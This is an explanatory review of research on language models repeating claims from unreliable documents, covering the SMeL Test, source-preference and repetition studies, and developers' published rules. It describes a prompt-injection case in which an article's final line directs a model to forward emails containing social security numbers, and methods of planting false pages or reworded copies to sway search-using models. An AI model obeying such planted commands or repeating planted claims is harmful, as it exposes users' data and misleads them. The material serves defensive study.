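# Why language models repeat untrustworthy documents in their context window

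## What counts as an untrustworthy document, and what should a model do with it?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often answer questions using documents such as search results, uploaded files and company records. Some of those documents are wrong, and others were never meant as fact, but models often repeat their claims anyway. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models a piece of fan fiction or an anonymous rant and told them to ignore untrustworthy sources. Most of the models still repeated the document's claims as fact.

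### How a document reaches a model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. This training adjusts numbers called parameters, or weights, so the facts the model can then state without any document are called its parametric knowledge. Developers then train the model to follow requests, which makes it an instruction-tuned model.

That further training uses a fixed format. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, the input to a model is a conversation, which is a list of messages. Each message has a role that shows its source: OpenAI (system), the company that built the application (developer), the person using it (user), the model itself (assistant), or a program such as a search engine (tool). The model's context window is all the text it can read when it produces an answer,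 including instructions and documents. The window has a size limit, which developers count in tokens, each about a word or part of a word. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds the limit, the software keeps the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know what was removed.

A user can paste or upload a document, or the model can request one from a search tool. The tool's response is added to the conversation as a new message, and the model runs again on the longer input. Fetching documents for a question and placing them in the context window before the model answers is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) gives the usual reason for doing this, which is that the knowledge stored in a model's parameters has gaps and goes out of date, and retraining is expensive.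 Early RAG systems mostly drew on small, vetted databases, but current assistants search the open web, which is not vetted.

Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the search tool returns an anonymous travel blog containing the sentence "The tower welcomed its first visitors in 1899, just in time for the new century." The right year is 1889, but nothing in the format marks the blog's sentence as false. The model receives it as ordinary tokens, with a label showing that a tool supplied them and perhaps a web address. If the model answers "1899", it has repeated the document's claim, much as Google's AI Overviews in 2024 repeated a joke about putting glue on pizza.

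A model's repetition rate is the share of trials in which it states an untrustworthy document's claim as fact. Ahdritz and Kleiman call this a hallucination rate, which can be confusing because "hallucination" more often means that a model made something up with no source.

### Grounds for distrust

A document is untrustworthy if its origin or content gives a reader good reason not to rely on its factual claims. A model needs different abilities to deal with different kinds of reasons.

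**Poor origin.** Ahdritz and Kleiman, two researchers at Harvard, sort sources by origin alone. They call a source trustworthy if its factual claims go through editorial review, as in an encyclopaedia or a respected newspaper. Such a source may be slanted or selective in its coverage, as long as its facts are reliably accurate. Forums, blogs and social media are "potentially trustworthy" because they mix useful material with jokes, anecdotes and propaganda. Fiction and wholly unattributed writing are "objectively untrustworthy". In one pair of their test documents, an entry in the style of the Encyclopaedia Britannica puts the annual budget of a made-up federal disability institute at $11 billion. The other document is a fan-fiction scene in which a mother remembers reading somewhere that the budget was $9.5 billion.

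A careful reader would not rely on a budget figure recalled by a fictional character, even though it might be right, because the writer had no duty to get it right and nobody checked it. Forum threads fall into a middle category that is harder to judge, because a thread may be the best source on why one model of washing machine leaks.

**A reliable source can contain false content.** Reporters make mistakes, and vandals edit encyclopaedia pages. OpenAI gives the example of an attacker altering a company's internal wiki. The web address doesn't help the model detect such errors, and may make them more credible. The model can only compare the claim with its parametric knowledge and other documents, or notice something odd on the page.

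A document counts as untrustworthy if the user or developer says it is. For example, a prompt might say, "Ignore the 2019 price list, we withdrew it." This is a distrust warning, a statement in the prompt that the model should not rely on a given document or source. The price list may look official, and it was once accurate, but the model only needs to follow the instruction, not judge the list's quality.

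Ahdritz and Kleiman used a vaguer instruction. They told models to evaluate their sources and discard the less trustworthy ones, but didn't identify which ones those were. A model can fail to follow this instruction because it misjudges which document is untrustworthy, or because it judges correctly but uses the document anyway. Naming the document in the warning rules out the first explanation.

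### Repeating a claim and obeying a command

Documents can also contain commands. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article of productivity tips and asks for a summary to email to colleagues. The article's last line is a command to search the user's email for "SSN", the abbreviation for a US social security number, and forward any matches to a stranger's address. Planting such commands for a model to carry out is called prompt injection. A model that forwards the emails is obeying a command rather than repeating a claim, as it would be if it wrote "regular team check-ins work best" in the summary.

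In OpenAI's approved answer, the model drafts the email with the tips and asks the user about the odd request at the end. It does not check whether the tips are true, which is reasonable because the user asked for a summary of that article.

The same text can lead a model either to follow an instruction or to vouch for a claim. In another of OpenAI's examples, a model looking up a tax credit finds a page that recommends a quick way to check eligibility, which is to visit a web address with your social security number and income typed into it. A model that opened the address with the user's real number in it would be following the page's instruction. If it only told the user that the service was a good way to check, it would be vouching for a claim, and the user would still have a chance to be suspicious. OpenAI wants the model to do neither and to point the user to official resources instead.

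This report is about models repeating a document's claims, which is in one respect a harder problem than models obeying its commands. Retrieved pages rarely contain commands that a model should follow, so a model can ignore all of them and lose very little. It cannot ignore all the claims, because they are the reason for fetching the page.

### What else the model has to go on

In the Eiffel Tower example, the blog contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, which researchers call a context-memory conflict. If the search had also returned a page from the tower's operator giving the year as 1889, the two pages would contradict each other, which is an inter-context conflict. A model can in principle detect either conflict without assessing who wrote the blog.

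Now suppose the user asks how many postcards a certain kiosk at the tower sold in its first summer. The blog's figure is 40,000. No other page mentions the kiosk, and the model learned nothing about it in training. Nothing contradicts the blog, so the only warning sign is its quality. Ahdritz and Kleiman created this situation by inventing every agency, crime and natural disaster in their synthetic documents, so that a model that produced the expected "fact" could only have taken it from the document in its context window.

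Parametric knowledge is an imperfect check on a document, even where it exists. Augenstein describes intra-memory conflict, in which contradictory training text about a fact leaves the model unstable on it. Augenstein also considers the question of when a document should override the model's knowledge underexplored. DynamicQA, a question set from Augenstein's research group, separates static facts, which have one permanent answer, from temporal facts, which change over time, and disputable facts, which depend on viewpoint. No single rule suits all three. A recent news page should override what a model learned about who holds an office, but a blog should not override what it learned about the year the Eiffel Tower opened. On a disputable fact, a single answer from either the document or the model may mislead.

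### Acceptable responses

A model that meets an untrustworthy document has three defensible ways to answer a factual question:

- **Abstain.** It declines to answer, for instance with "I don't know" or "I found no reliable source for that." This suits the postcard question, where the blog is all there is.
- **Prefer the better source.** It answers "1889" from the operator's page, or from its parametric knowledge if that is solid, and leaves the blog out.
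- **Report the claim with its source.** It writes that an anonymous blog puts the sales at 40,000 and that nothing else confirms the figure.

When a model attributes a doubtful claim to its source, it also has to state the doubt. "According to one website, the tower opened in 1899" accurately reports what the website says, but most people would still believe the wrong year. Declining to answer also has a drawback, because the document may have been right and the user gets no information.

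In one task of Ahdritz and Kleiman's test, the model gets a single objectively untrustworthy document that contains an answer, and it should abstain. In another, two documents of very different quality disagree slightly, and the model should give the figure from the better one. A third task asks for a factual summary based on a good document and a bad one, and the model should leave out anything that only the bad one contains.

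Their scoring makes little allowance for attribution. An answer that offers both figures counts as wrong, and a summary fails if it includes the bad document's fact, so a summary that reported the $9.5 billion and called it fan fiction would presumably fail too. This is strict but fair, since the prompt told the models to discard such sources. Still, some of the failures counted this way could be milder than a flat false statement.

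All of this assumes that the user wants to know about the world. A user who asks for the plot of the fan-fiction story wants to know about the document, and leaving out the $9.5 billion because no reliable source supports it would make the summary worse. The same goes for a historian who asks what a propaganda leaflet alleged. Whether repeating a document's claim is an error therefore depends on what the user asked for.

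Requests often don't make clear whether the user wants to know what a document says or what is true. "Summarise these pages about the institute" could mean either, which is presumably why Ahdritz and Kleiman asked for a *factual* summary. Some benchmarks reward models for answering according to the supplied document, whether or not it is true, which researchers call context faithfulness. Augenstein adds that developers build one general-purpose model for both creative work and finding things out. Users may welcome invention in a story, but they don't want it in a factual answer.

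### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have both published rules on how they intend their models to treat supplied documents. OpenAI admits that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic attaches a similar warning to its own rules.

That document is a constitution that Anthropic uses to train its general-access models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) use the term "conversational inputs" for tool results, documents, search results and the reports that one copy of Claude receives from others working under it. Their rule is that Claude should treat any instructions in this material as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should note them and then act on the guidance of the people it works for.

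Askell and colleagues ask Claude to use "good judgment" about claims in documents. Claude might reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". They do not define a low-quality website or say whether Claude should abstain, prefer a better source or attribute the claim. Using a rule for commands and judgement for claims fits the rest of the constitution, which generally favours judgement and keeps firm rules for cases such as those where their absence would invite manipulation. Hidden commands are an obvious example. But people who want a model to repeat something false can plant a claim as easily as a command, and Claude has only its judgement to rely on when it meets a planted claim.

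OpenAI ranks instructions in a "chain of command". In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's root rules come first, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and then by guidelines that context can override. Tool messages and quoted or untrusted text are at the bottom, with "No Authority", and a model should ignore such content unless a higher-level instruction gives it authority. This sentence comes from a passage on how to find the applicable instructions, so it probably isn't meant to ban all use of search results. OpenAI has since described the chain of command as "a framework for deciding which instructions should apply in a given situation". It has also trained models on conflicts between instructions of different rank, and reports that they became more robust to prompt injection in tool outputs. Because that result concerns commands, it doesn't show whether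 the same models became any less likely to repeat a false date.

The ranking does settle the case where the user has declared a document untrustworthy. If a user says "ignore the 2019 price list", that has the authority of a user instruction and the price list has none, so a model that quotes the old prices as current has disobeyed the user as well as misinformed them.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since the summer of 2026, and both revisions come closer to addressing claims. The August update clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A premise is usually an assumption in a question, though the user may well have picked it up from an untrustworthy page. On October 29, OpenAI reorganised the whole text around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.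 The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", but third-party manipulation is now one of three named sources of risk.

The October version also has a new section called "Consider context carefully", which covers files and tool results as well as memories of earlier conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, quotes the section's main rule for the model: "It should not use or mention context merely because it is available." The model should weigh the benefit of using a piece of context against the risk that it is out of date, misread or meant for a different audience.

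This principle applies directly to the travel blog, since a page's presence in the context window is no reason to repeat it. The examples KIberblick picks out are mostly about privacy and personalisation, such as a pregnancy that must not be mentioned in an email to colleagues. But one involves an unverified claim. An agent that automatically pays a user's bills finds that the bank details have changed, and it should ask the user before sending the money.

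## How often do models repeat a source they were told to disregard?

The SMeL Test, which Ahdritz and Kleiman published in August 2025, measured how models handle doubtful sources. When a plainly poor source was the only document that answered the question, OpenAI's o3 repeated the source's claim in at least 99% of trials. When a reputable document gave a different figure, o3 nearly always used the reputable document's figure. The models tested date from early 2025, and their makers have since replaced them several times.

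### How the test works

For the SMeL (Synthetic Media Literacy) test, Ahdritz and Kleiman invented 200 US government agencies, 200 famous crimes and 200 natural disasters. Each had one numerical fact, such as an agency's budget, the number of witnesses to a crime or the death toll of a disaster.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then wrote documents containing the fact in the style of seven sources. These were, roughly from best to worst, Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous, unmoderated forum 4chan, the story site fanfiction.net, and "Unknown", which covers rambling conspiratorial texts with no author. A label on each document gave its supposed web address. Ahdritz and Kleiman added fifteen irrelevant documents from C4, a large public collection of web text, to imitate a search that returns mostly useless pages.

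For the made-up disability institute described earlier, the question might be how large its annual budget is. In the lone-source task, the model is given the fan-fiction scene and the fifteen irrelevant pages, and it should reply "I don't know".

In the contradiction task, the model also sees the Britannica entry, which gives $11 billion. The story gives $9.5 billion, a slightly altered version of Britannica's figure. Both figures are plausible for a federal agency, so the model has to choose based on the source, and the right answer is $11 billion.

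In the summary task, each of the two documents contains a fact that the other lacks, but they don't contradict each other. For one invented agency, only the fan fiction mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program", so a summary failed if it mentioned the programme.

Ahdritz and Kleiman used the same prompt for both question tasks. They told the model to write only the answer, or "I don't know". It could consult the documents but didn't have to. If it did, it should "evaluate the quality of sources and discard those that are less trustworthy". The summary prompt ended with the same advice.

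Ahdritz and Kleiman tested ten models. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates, in per cent, for seven of them across the different sources.

| Model | Lone bad source | Good source contradicts bad one | Summary from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99–100 | 1–8, but 28 for one pair | 41–87 |
| o4-mini | 96–100 | 1–7 | 24–79 |
| o3-mini | 98–100 | 1–8 | 14–78 |
| GPT-4o | 99–100 | 10–34 | 20–79 |
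| Claude 3.7 (reasoning off) | 83–100 | 7–34 | 32–91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71 | 3–29 | 5–67 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 13–40 | 52–91 |

An error means something different in each column. With a single source, it is a failure to abstain. In the contradiction task, it is any answer other than the good source's figure, including "I don't know". A summary counts as an error if it includes the bad document's fact, which a second language model checks.

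### One bad source and nothing else

Nine of the ten models repeated the lone document's claim at least 83% of the time, and six of them never fell below 95%. The rates differed little between 4chan posts, stories and anonymous rants. Claude 3.7 was a partial exception, repeating claims from rants 83% of the time and claims from fan fiction nearly 100% of the time.

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained often. It repeated 37% of the claims from 4chan, 47% of those from unattributed rants and 71% of those from fan fiction. These rates are less precise than the other models' rates, with error margins of 7 or 8 points either way. Margins of that size correspond to about 150 questions, while the other models answered 600.

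Gemini's lower rate may partly reflect general caution rather than a better ability to act on source quality. Ahdritz and Kleiman don't report how often the models abstained when the lone document was a good one, so Gemini may also have replied "I don't know" when a lone Britannica entry had the answer. In another part of the test, it answered "I don't know" in 22% of cases even though its context included a Reuters article containing the answer.

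o3, o4-mini and o3-mini are reasoning models, which means that OpenAI trained them to write out intermediate thinking before they answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro is one too. Ahdritz and Kleiman write that reasoning models do much better across all three tasks, but for the lone-source task this is true only of Gemini. o3 did no better than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in this way.

### A good source against a bad one

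Error rates fell sharply when a good source contradicted the bad one. GPT-4o's fell from over 99% with a lone source to between 10% and 34%, and o3's fell to between 1% and 8%, with one exception. When Wikipedia contradicted an unattributed rant, o3 got 27.7% of the answers wrong. On the same pair, o4-mini got 3.2% wrong, and o3 itself got fewer than 5% wrong when Britannica or the New York Times replaced Wikipedia. Ahdritz and Kleiman don't explain the exception, and it could easily be a fault in that run, since nothing else in o3's results resembles it.

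Some of the fall would have happened even if the models had ignored which source each figure came from. A model that chose between the two figures at random would be wrong 50% of the time. GPT-4o's error rate was well below that, but Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was only slightly below it, at 46%, when the New York Times contradicted Reddit.

Most of the models repeated Reddit more often than the other poor sources, and fan fiction somewhat more often than 4chan. GPT-4o's 34% error rate came from tests that paired Reddit with the New York Times. When the poor source was 4chan, its error rate was 10% to 13%. Giving Reddit some credit is not unreasonable, since Ahdritz and Kleiman put forums in their middle category rather than with fiction.

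Bigger models were not reliably better. The 4-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 both failed the lone-source task almost every time. In the contradiction task, the larger version improved most clearly against unattributed rants, where errors fell from 30–42% to 16–29%. Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on several pairs. o3-mini beat GPT-4o by a wide margin despite probably being smaller, and here reasoning does seem to have helped.

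The order of the documents also mattered for some models. Ahdritz and Kleiman shuffled the documents at random, so they could compare trials where the good source came first with trials where it came second. Llama 3.3 70B tended to side with the earlier source and GPT-4o with the later one. The largest gap was for GPT-4o on Wikipedia against Reddit, where its accuracy was 15 to 29 points lower when Wikipedia came first. Gemma 3 27B and o3-mini were mostly unaffected. Every model made errors in both orders, so position explains only part of the problem.

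#### Real news articles

GPT-4o wrote all the documents described so far, and an imitation of 4chan may be easier or harder to recognise than the real thing. As a check, Ahdritz and Kleiman found 413 pairs of real news articles, mostly from 2016 and 2017. Each pair had one article from Reuters and one from a site that PolitiFact or Wikipedia had marked as unreliable, covering the same topic within five days of each other.

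Because the models might have remembered the news itself, Ahdritz and Kleiman inserted an invented detail, either a shirt colour or a watch brand, about someone who appeared in both articles. In one pair, Colin Powell wore a yellow shirt in one article and a pink one in the other.

Error rates were higher on the news articles than on the synthetic documents. GPT-4o rose from an average of 20% to 29%, Llama 3.3 70B from 32% to 43%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 9% to 24%. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that two news articles are more alike than a newspaper report and a 4chan post, so a model has fewer stylistic cues for telling them apart.

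Gemini's 24% error rate overstates how often it repeated the unreliable article, though, because it includes the 22% of cases in which the model answered "I don't know." Gemini gave the unreliable article's detail in only about 2% of cases. When Ahdritz and Kleiman asked it to explain its abstentions, it usually replied that the articles conflicted, while also calling Reuters more trustworthy. They regard this as a failure to act on the model's own assessment of the sources, and a user who wanted the answer would agree.

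### Why one more document makes such a difference

Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude from the contrast that the models recognise differences in source quality but have trouble "refraining from blindly copying information from context". They suspect that this is partly caused by the way developers train models on web text.

The two tasks may also differ so much for a simpler reason. To choose between two sources, a model needs only a slight preference. If it gives Britannica even a little more weight than fan fiction, it can answer with Britannica's figure every time. To abstain, it needs a minimum standard for using a document at all, and it has to give no answer when the only document falls below that standard. A model could rank sources perfectly and still have a standard so low that every document meets it. It would then do well on contradictions and nearly always fail the lone-source task,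 as o3 did.

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same contrast without any difference in source quality. Its data set has 959 multiple-choice questions, each with "Insufficient information" as an option. Each question comes with a true passage and a false one that are identical except for the answer. Among questions that a model had answered correctly with no passage, the false passage alone made the models switch to its wrong answer in 75.4% of cases. With the true passage added, the rate was 21.0%.

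Wang and colleagues gave the models no advice about how to use the passages, and the models could not tell from a passage's origin whether it was true. Adding the true passage must therefore have helped for some other reason, most likely because it agreed with what the models already knew. This suggests that part of the improvement in the SMeL Test could also come simply from the presence of a rival answer. The order of the passages also had a large effect, with the models choosing the wrong answer in 38.1% of cases when the false passage came first and in 3.9% when the true one did. All six models were fairly small and open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and Wang and colleagues ran them without reasoning.

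In a summary, the bad document is again the only source for its fact, but the model can leave the fact out without admitting that it doesn't know something. When the bad source wasn't Reddit, GPT-4o included the fact in 20% to 46% of summaries, compared with over 99% of answers when Ahdritz and Kleiman asked a direct question about a lone source. Direct questions seem to elicit claims that a model would often omit if it could. Some of the omissions may be due to chance, though, because a short summary lacks room for many facts, and Ahdritz and Kleiman don't report how often the summaries also left out the good document's fact.

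The highest summary rates in the table, 79% for GPT-4o and 87% for o3, both come from combining a Reddit thread with a New York Times article. A reader might want some of the thread's content in a summary, so these rates are weaker evidence of a failure than the 56% of o3's summaries that included a fact from fan fiction when the good source was the New York Times.

o3 did worse than GPT-4o on 11 of the 12 source pairs in the summary task, even though it had done far better on contradictions. It may write fuller summaries, which would give stray facts more room. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. Leaving Reddit aside, it included the bad document's fact in 5% to 25% of summaries, sometimes after noting in its own reasoning that the source was unreliable.

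### How much of this is down to the test itself?

A repetition rate of 99% is so high that the set-up may have produced it. Ahdritz and Kleiman describe the models as "explicitly told to ignore the unreliable source", but their prompt was milder than that. It didn't name a source, and it told the model to discard sources that were "less trustworthy" than others.

The comparison makes sense in the contradiction task because one of the two relevant documents is clearly worse. In the lone-source task, it is unclear what the model should compare the fan fiction with, because the only other documents are fifteen pages about something else. The advice could reasonably mean "use the best source you have", which in this task is the fan fiction.

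The permission to abstain is also loosely worded. The model may write "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer, but a model that has just read a figure arguably does know it. Ahdritz and Kleiman could have written, "If the only page that answers the question is unreliable, reply 'I don't know'." A model that still gave the figure would then have clearly disobeyed an instruction, whereas under the actual prompt it has only ignored a hint.

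The advice is still a fairly strong hint. A human research assistant given the same advice, with only a scene from fanfiction.net as evidence, would be unlikely to report the budget as a plain fact. The result therefore shows poor judgement by the models, but not that they disobey explicit instructions about a named document.

The instruction to write only the answer made things worse, because the models had to either give the number without qualification or give no number at all. A good assistant might say that the only figure it could find was in a piece of fan fiction. Some of the models would probably have added a caution like this in an ordinary conversation, but the lone-source task can't detect that. Its rates measure how often a model relies on the document when it has to be brief, and they may well overstate how often a chatbot user would see the claim without a warning.

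#### Invented facts

The institute doesn't exist, so neither $11 billion nor $9.5 billion is a correct figure for its budget. The lone-source task therefore measures whether a model relies on a bad source, not whether it says something false.

A more serious difficulty is that the models occasionally suspected the facts were fictional. A model that thinks it is doing an exercise might treat it as a reading test, in which the right answer is whatever the text contains, or it might become more cautious and abstain. Ahdritz and Kleiman reply that a model should follow the instruction and discard untrustworthy web addresses in either case. They add that models might react the same way to real events after their training ended, because those would be just as unfamiliar.

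Inventing the facts rules out parametric knowledge and also keeps the test usable for longer. Real test questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, but Ahdritz and Kleiman can generate a new set whenever they need one.

Ahdritz and Kleiman accept that GPT-4o's imitations differ from real writing in ways that may matter, and that the test may have been unfair to models that rely on fine details of style. Using real news articles addresses this only in part, because they did so only for the contradiction task. The most striking result, the near-total failure with a lone source, comes entirely from synthetic documents.

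#### The grader and the narrow range of tasks

Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models under test, graded the summaries. It listed the concrete facts that each document shared with the summary, and the summary failed if the bad document's fact was among them. This is harder to judge than whether an answer matches a number, because a summary may allude to a grant programme without naming it, or mention something so general that it could have come from either document. Ahdritz and Kleiman report no comparison with human graders, so small differences between models on this task don't mean much. But grading errors can't easily explain the gap between Gemini's 7% and Claude's 79% for Britannica with fan fiction.

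Ahdritz and Kleiman also point out that they tested only short questions and short summaries, with at most two relevant documents at a time. A research assistant that reads fifty pages has more chances to find a contradiction, but also more bad pages to repeat claims from.

### Where newer models stand

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the SMeL Test on 2026 models, but several newer experiments cover parts of it. The closest to the lone-source task is *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026), a small study by an independent researcher. Bronder asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of an item with a meaningless name. The model could answer with one of three codes or with ABSTAIN, which Bronder defined as the reply to give when the context gave an insufficient basis for a choice.

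When no record named the item, the model abstained in all 36 trials. When a tool result contained a record with the wrong code, the model gave that code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the experiment four days later. In another version, Bronder announced two records in advance and told the model to inspect both, although only one concerned the item. The model gave the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the code came from a tool and in 60 of 60 when it was in ordinary text.

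A strong reasoning model of 2026 still relied on a lone unsupported claim 29% to 100% of the time, depending on the set-up. But most of these records looked respectable, so this isn't quite the SMeL failure. A person who looked up a code and found it in one of them would probably give it too.

In one version, Bronder gave the model a reason to doubt the record by marking it "unchecked" and adding two caution notices. The model still gave the wrong code in 15 of the 24 trials where the record was wrong, about as often as before. But the model could not tell which codes were wrong, so the comparison should also include the 12 trials where the record was right. Across all 36 trials, the model gave the record's code 25 times without the marking and 18 times with it. The marking may have made it somewhat more careful, but the numbers are too small to be sure. In a separate run where the model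 could check the code with a reliable tool, it did so every time and never gave a wrong code.

The lone-source problem also occurs in live products. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published single pages on topics where almost nothing else existed. These pages turned up in 31% of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, and only 26.8% of the content that the answers used or cited carried a warning.

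When better sources are available, the best models of 2026 rarely repeat untrustworthy ones, but rates vary widely between models. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) planted false recommendations among real search results and tested 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed one, GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the SMeL Test's, because the planted pages promoted products and services and were written to look credible.

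Newer models differ just as much in how they respond when the prompt describes a source as unreliable. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, told models that a source with 20% accuracy had picked a particular answer, which was in fact wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched from a correct answer to that one in 2.6% of cases, Gemma 4 in 1.3%, GPT-5.4 in 7.4% and Qwen3 in 27.3%. When they gave the source's accuracy as 90%, the rate rose to 58.6% for Gemma 4 and 20.3% for Claude, but hardly changed for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3. So at least two of the four models took the stated reliability into account.

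Models seem to do much worse when they have to judge for themselves whether a source is reliable. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a news site had given a different figure, and asked it to answer again. A model should move its answer further towards a reliable site's figure than towards an unreliable one's, but the models did so in 51% or 52% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. Larger and newer models were no better.

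This doesn't necessarily contradict the SMeL Test, in which even GPT-4o ranked sources quite well, because the two studies presented sources differently. Ahdritz and Kleiman put an encyclopaedia entry next to a piece of fan fiction, so the model could compare their styles. Ashkinaze and colleagues gave only the name of one news site at a time, so the model had nothing to compare it with, much as in the lone-source task. Their measure may also slightly underrate the strongest models. GPT-5 kept a correct answer in 92% of the cases where a site contradicted it, so it had few chances to treat one site differently from another.

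## What makes a model side with one document over another?

In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) asked Google Search unambiguous questions and found that up to 25% of them could bring back contradictory text. In the SMeL Test, most models usually resolved such conflicts in favour of the better source. But a Britannica entry and a fan-fiction scene differ in web address, style and genre, so that test can't show which of these features the models relied on. Other researchers have varied the features separately.

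### The name of the source

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, compared documents that differed only in the disputed fact and the name of the source. They took 373 fictional entities, such as people, buildings and organisations, and changed one attribute at a time to an equally plausible value, producing 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. Each description was a plain table, so neither had a more credible style, and because the entities were fictional, the models had no knowledge of them from training.

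They then attributed the tables to invented government agencies, local newspapers, named people, or social media users with handles such as @GrantedMortal7505. They tested 13 open-weight, instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had to choose between answer A and answer B.

The source preference metric is the change in an answer's probability when the prompt names the sources:

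*source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A with no sources named)*

Suppose one table lists a fictional museum's opening year as 1962 (answer A) and another lists it as 1968 (answer B). With no sources given, the model assigns A a probability of 0.45 and B 0.30. Counting only these two answers, the probability of A is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. When the prompt attributes the first table to a civil registry and the second to a social media user, that probability rises to 0.72. The source preference is therefore 0.72 − 0.60, or 12 percentage points in favour of the registry. The subtraction removes any preference the model already had for 1962. Schuster and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

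All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the models overall ranked government first and newspapers second, with individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

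The personal traits of a document's source had only a weak effect. Most models slightly preferred people with academic titles, older people and women. The preference for women is the opposite of what studies of human readers have found.

Which source a model rates as more credible is an imperfect guide to which one it will follow. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour in 195 combinations of model and source contrast. In 139, the stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour and stronger. In 38, it was the reverse.

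A model has no basis for choosing between two equally plausible tables with no sources, so Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". Seven of the models gave this option an average probability below 3%, and only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than half (59%). Naming the sources made little difference for most models, and 11 of the 13 still produced the same ranking.

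Schuster and colleagues found this ranking in fairly small models by measuring the probability of a single answer token, with no reasoning or written answer. There is some evidence from medicine that larger models also respond to who is speaking. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added one false sentence supporting a wrong option to medical questions, and tested 11 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the questions each model had answered correctly without the sentence, the models got 69.5% wrong when the sentence cited an authority such as a clinical guideline, 65.2% when it had no source, and 18.5% when it was presented as the patient's own belief.

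Leaving out the source therefore made models only slightly less likely to side with a medical claim, although Schuster and colleagues found that models were clearly less likely to side with a table that had no source. The results may differ because the label on those tables stated that no source was available, while a bare sentence in a medical question doesn't draw attention to the missing source.

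Zhou and colleagues also tested a real conflict, in which the prompt contained a true sentence for the right option and a false one for every wrong option. The average error rate on questions the models had previously answered correctly fell from 51.5% to 18.7%. For GPT-5.4 with reasoning, it fell from 36.1% to 4.2%. The SMeL Test showed the same contrast.

Schuster and colleagues' ranking compares kinds of source, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues compared individual news sites and found that models barely distinguish reliable ones from unreliable ones. Both results could hold if models have learned that government agencies are more credible than anonymous accounts without learning much about the record of any particular site. In that case, an official-sounding name could make models more likely to believe a false page, since the models in *Whose Facts Win?* favored government agencies that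 don't exist.

Large models with search tools may be better at choosing which pages to cite. *SourceBench* (2026), which scores the web pages that AI answers cite, ranked GPT-5 first overall and found it especially good at choosing authoritative organisations, authors and sites. The benchmark measures citation quality, so it doesn't show which page's claim GPT-5 would repeat if two pages disagreed.

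### Repetition and majorities

A model can favour a claim from a weak source over one from a strong source if the weak source's claim appears twice. Schuster and colleagues gave models two conflicting tables, one from a government agency and one from a social media user, the highest and lowest sources in their ranking. When they showed the user's table a second time under the same name, all 13 models favoured the user's answer, even though the second copy added no information. The source preference moved by 30 percentage points on average.

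Two tables now outnumbered one, so Schuster and colleagues tested whether the models were siding with the majority. Attributing the two copies to two different users moved the preference by 34 points, only slightly more than before. When both users' names appeared above a single table, so that the claim had two sources but appeared only once, the preference moved by just 6 points and the models still sided with the government.

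Most of the effect therefore comes from repeating the text, and very little from how many people made the statement. A careful reader, by contrast, would give some weight to a second independent witness and none to a second copy of the same statement.

The source's name can also have little influence. For Gemma 3 4B, the preference for government sources over social media was only 3.4 points, so a 33-point shift from repetition reversed it.

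Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the sources' credibility, and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked better.

Software can easily find and remove exact copies of a table. Reworded copies are harder to catch, and they may also sway a model. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, GroupQA, in which several documents paraphrasing one argument could outweigh documents that offered distinct support. Someone who wants a model to repeat a false claim could publish it on several pages in slightly different words.

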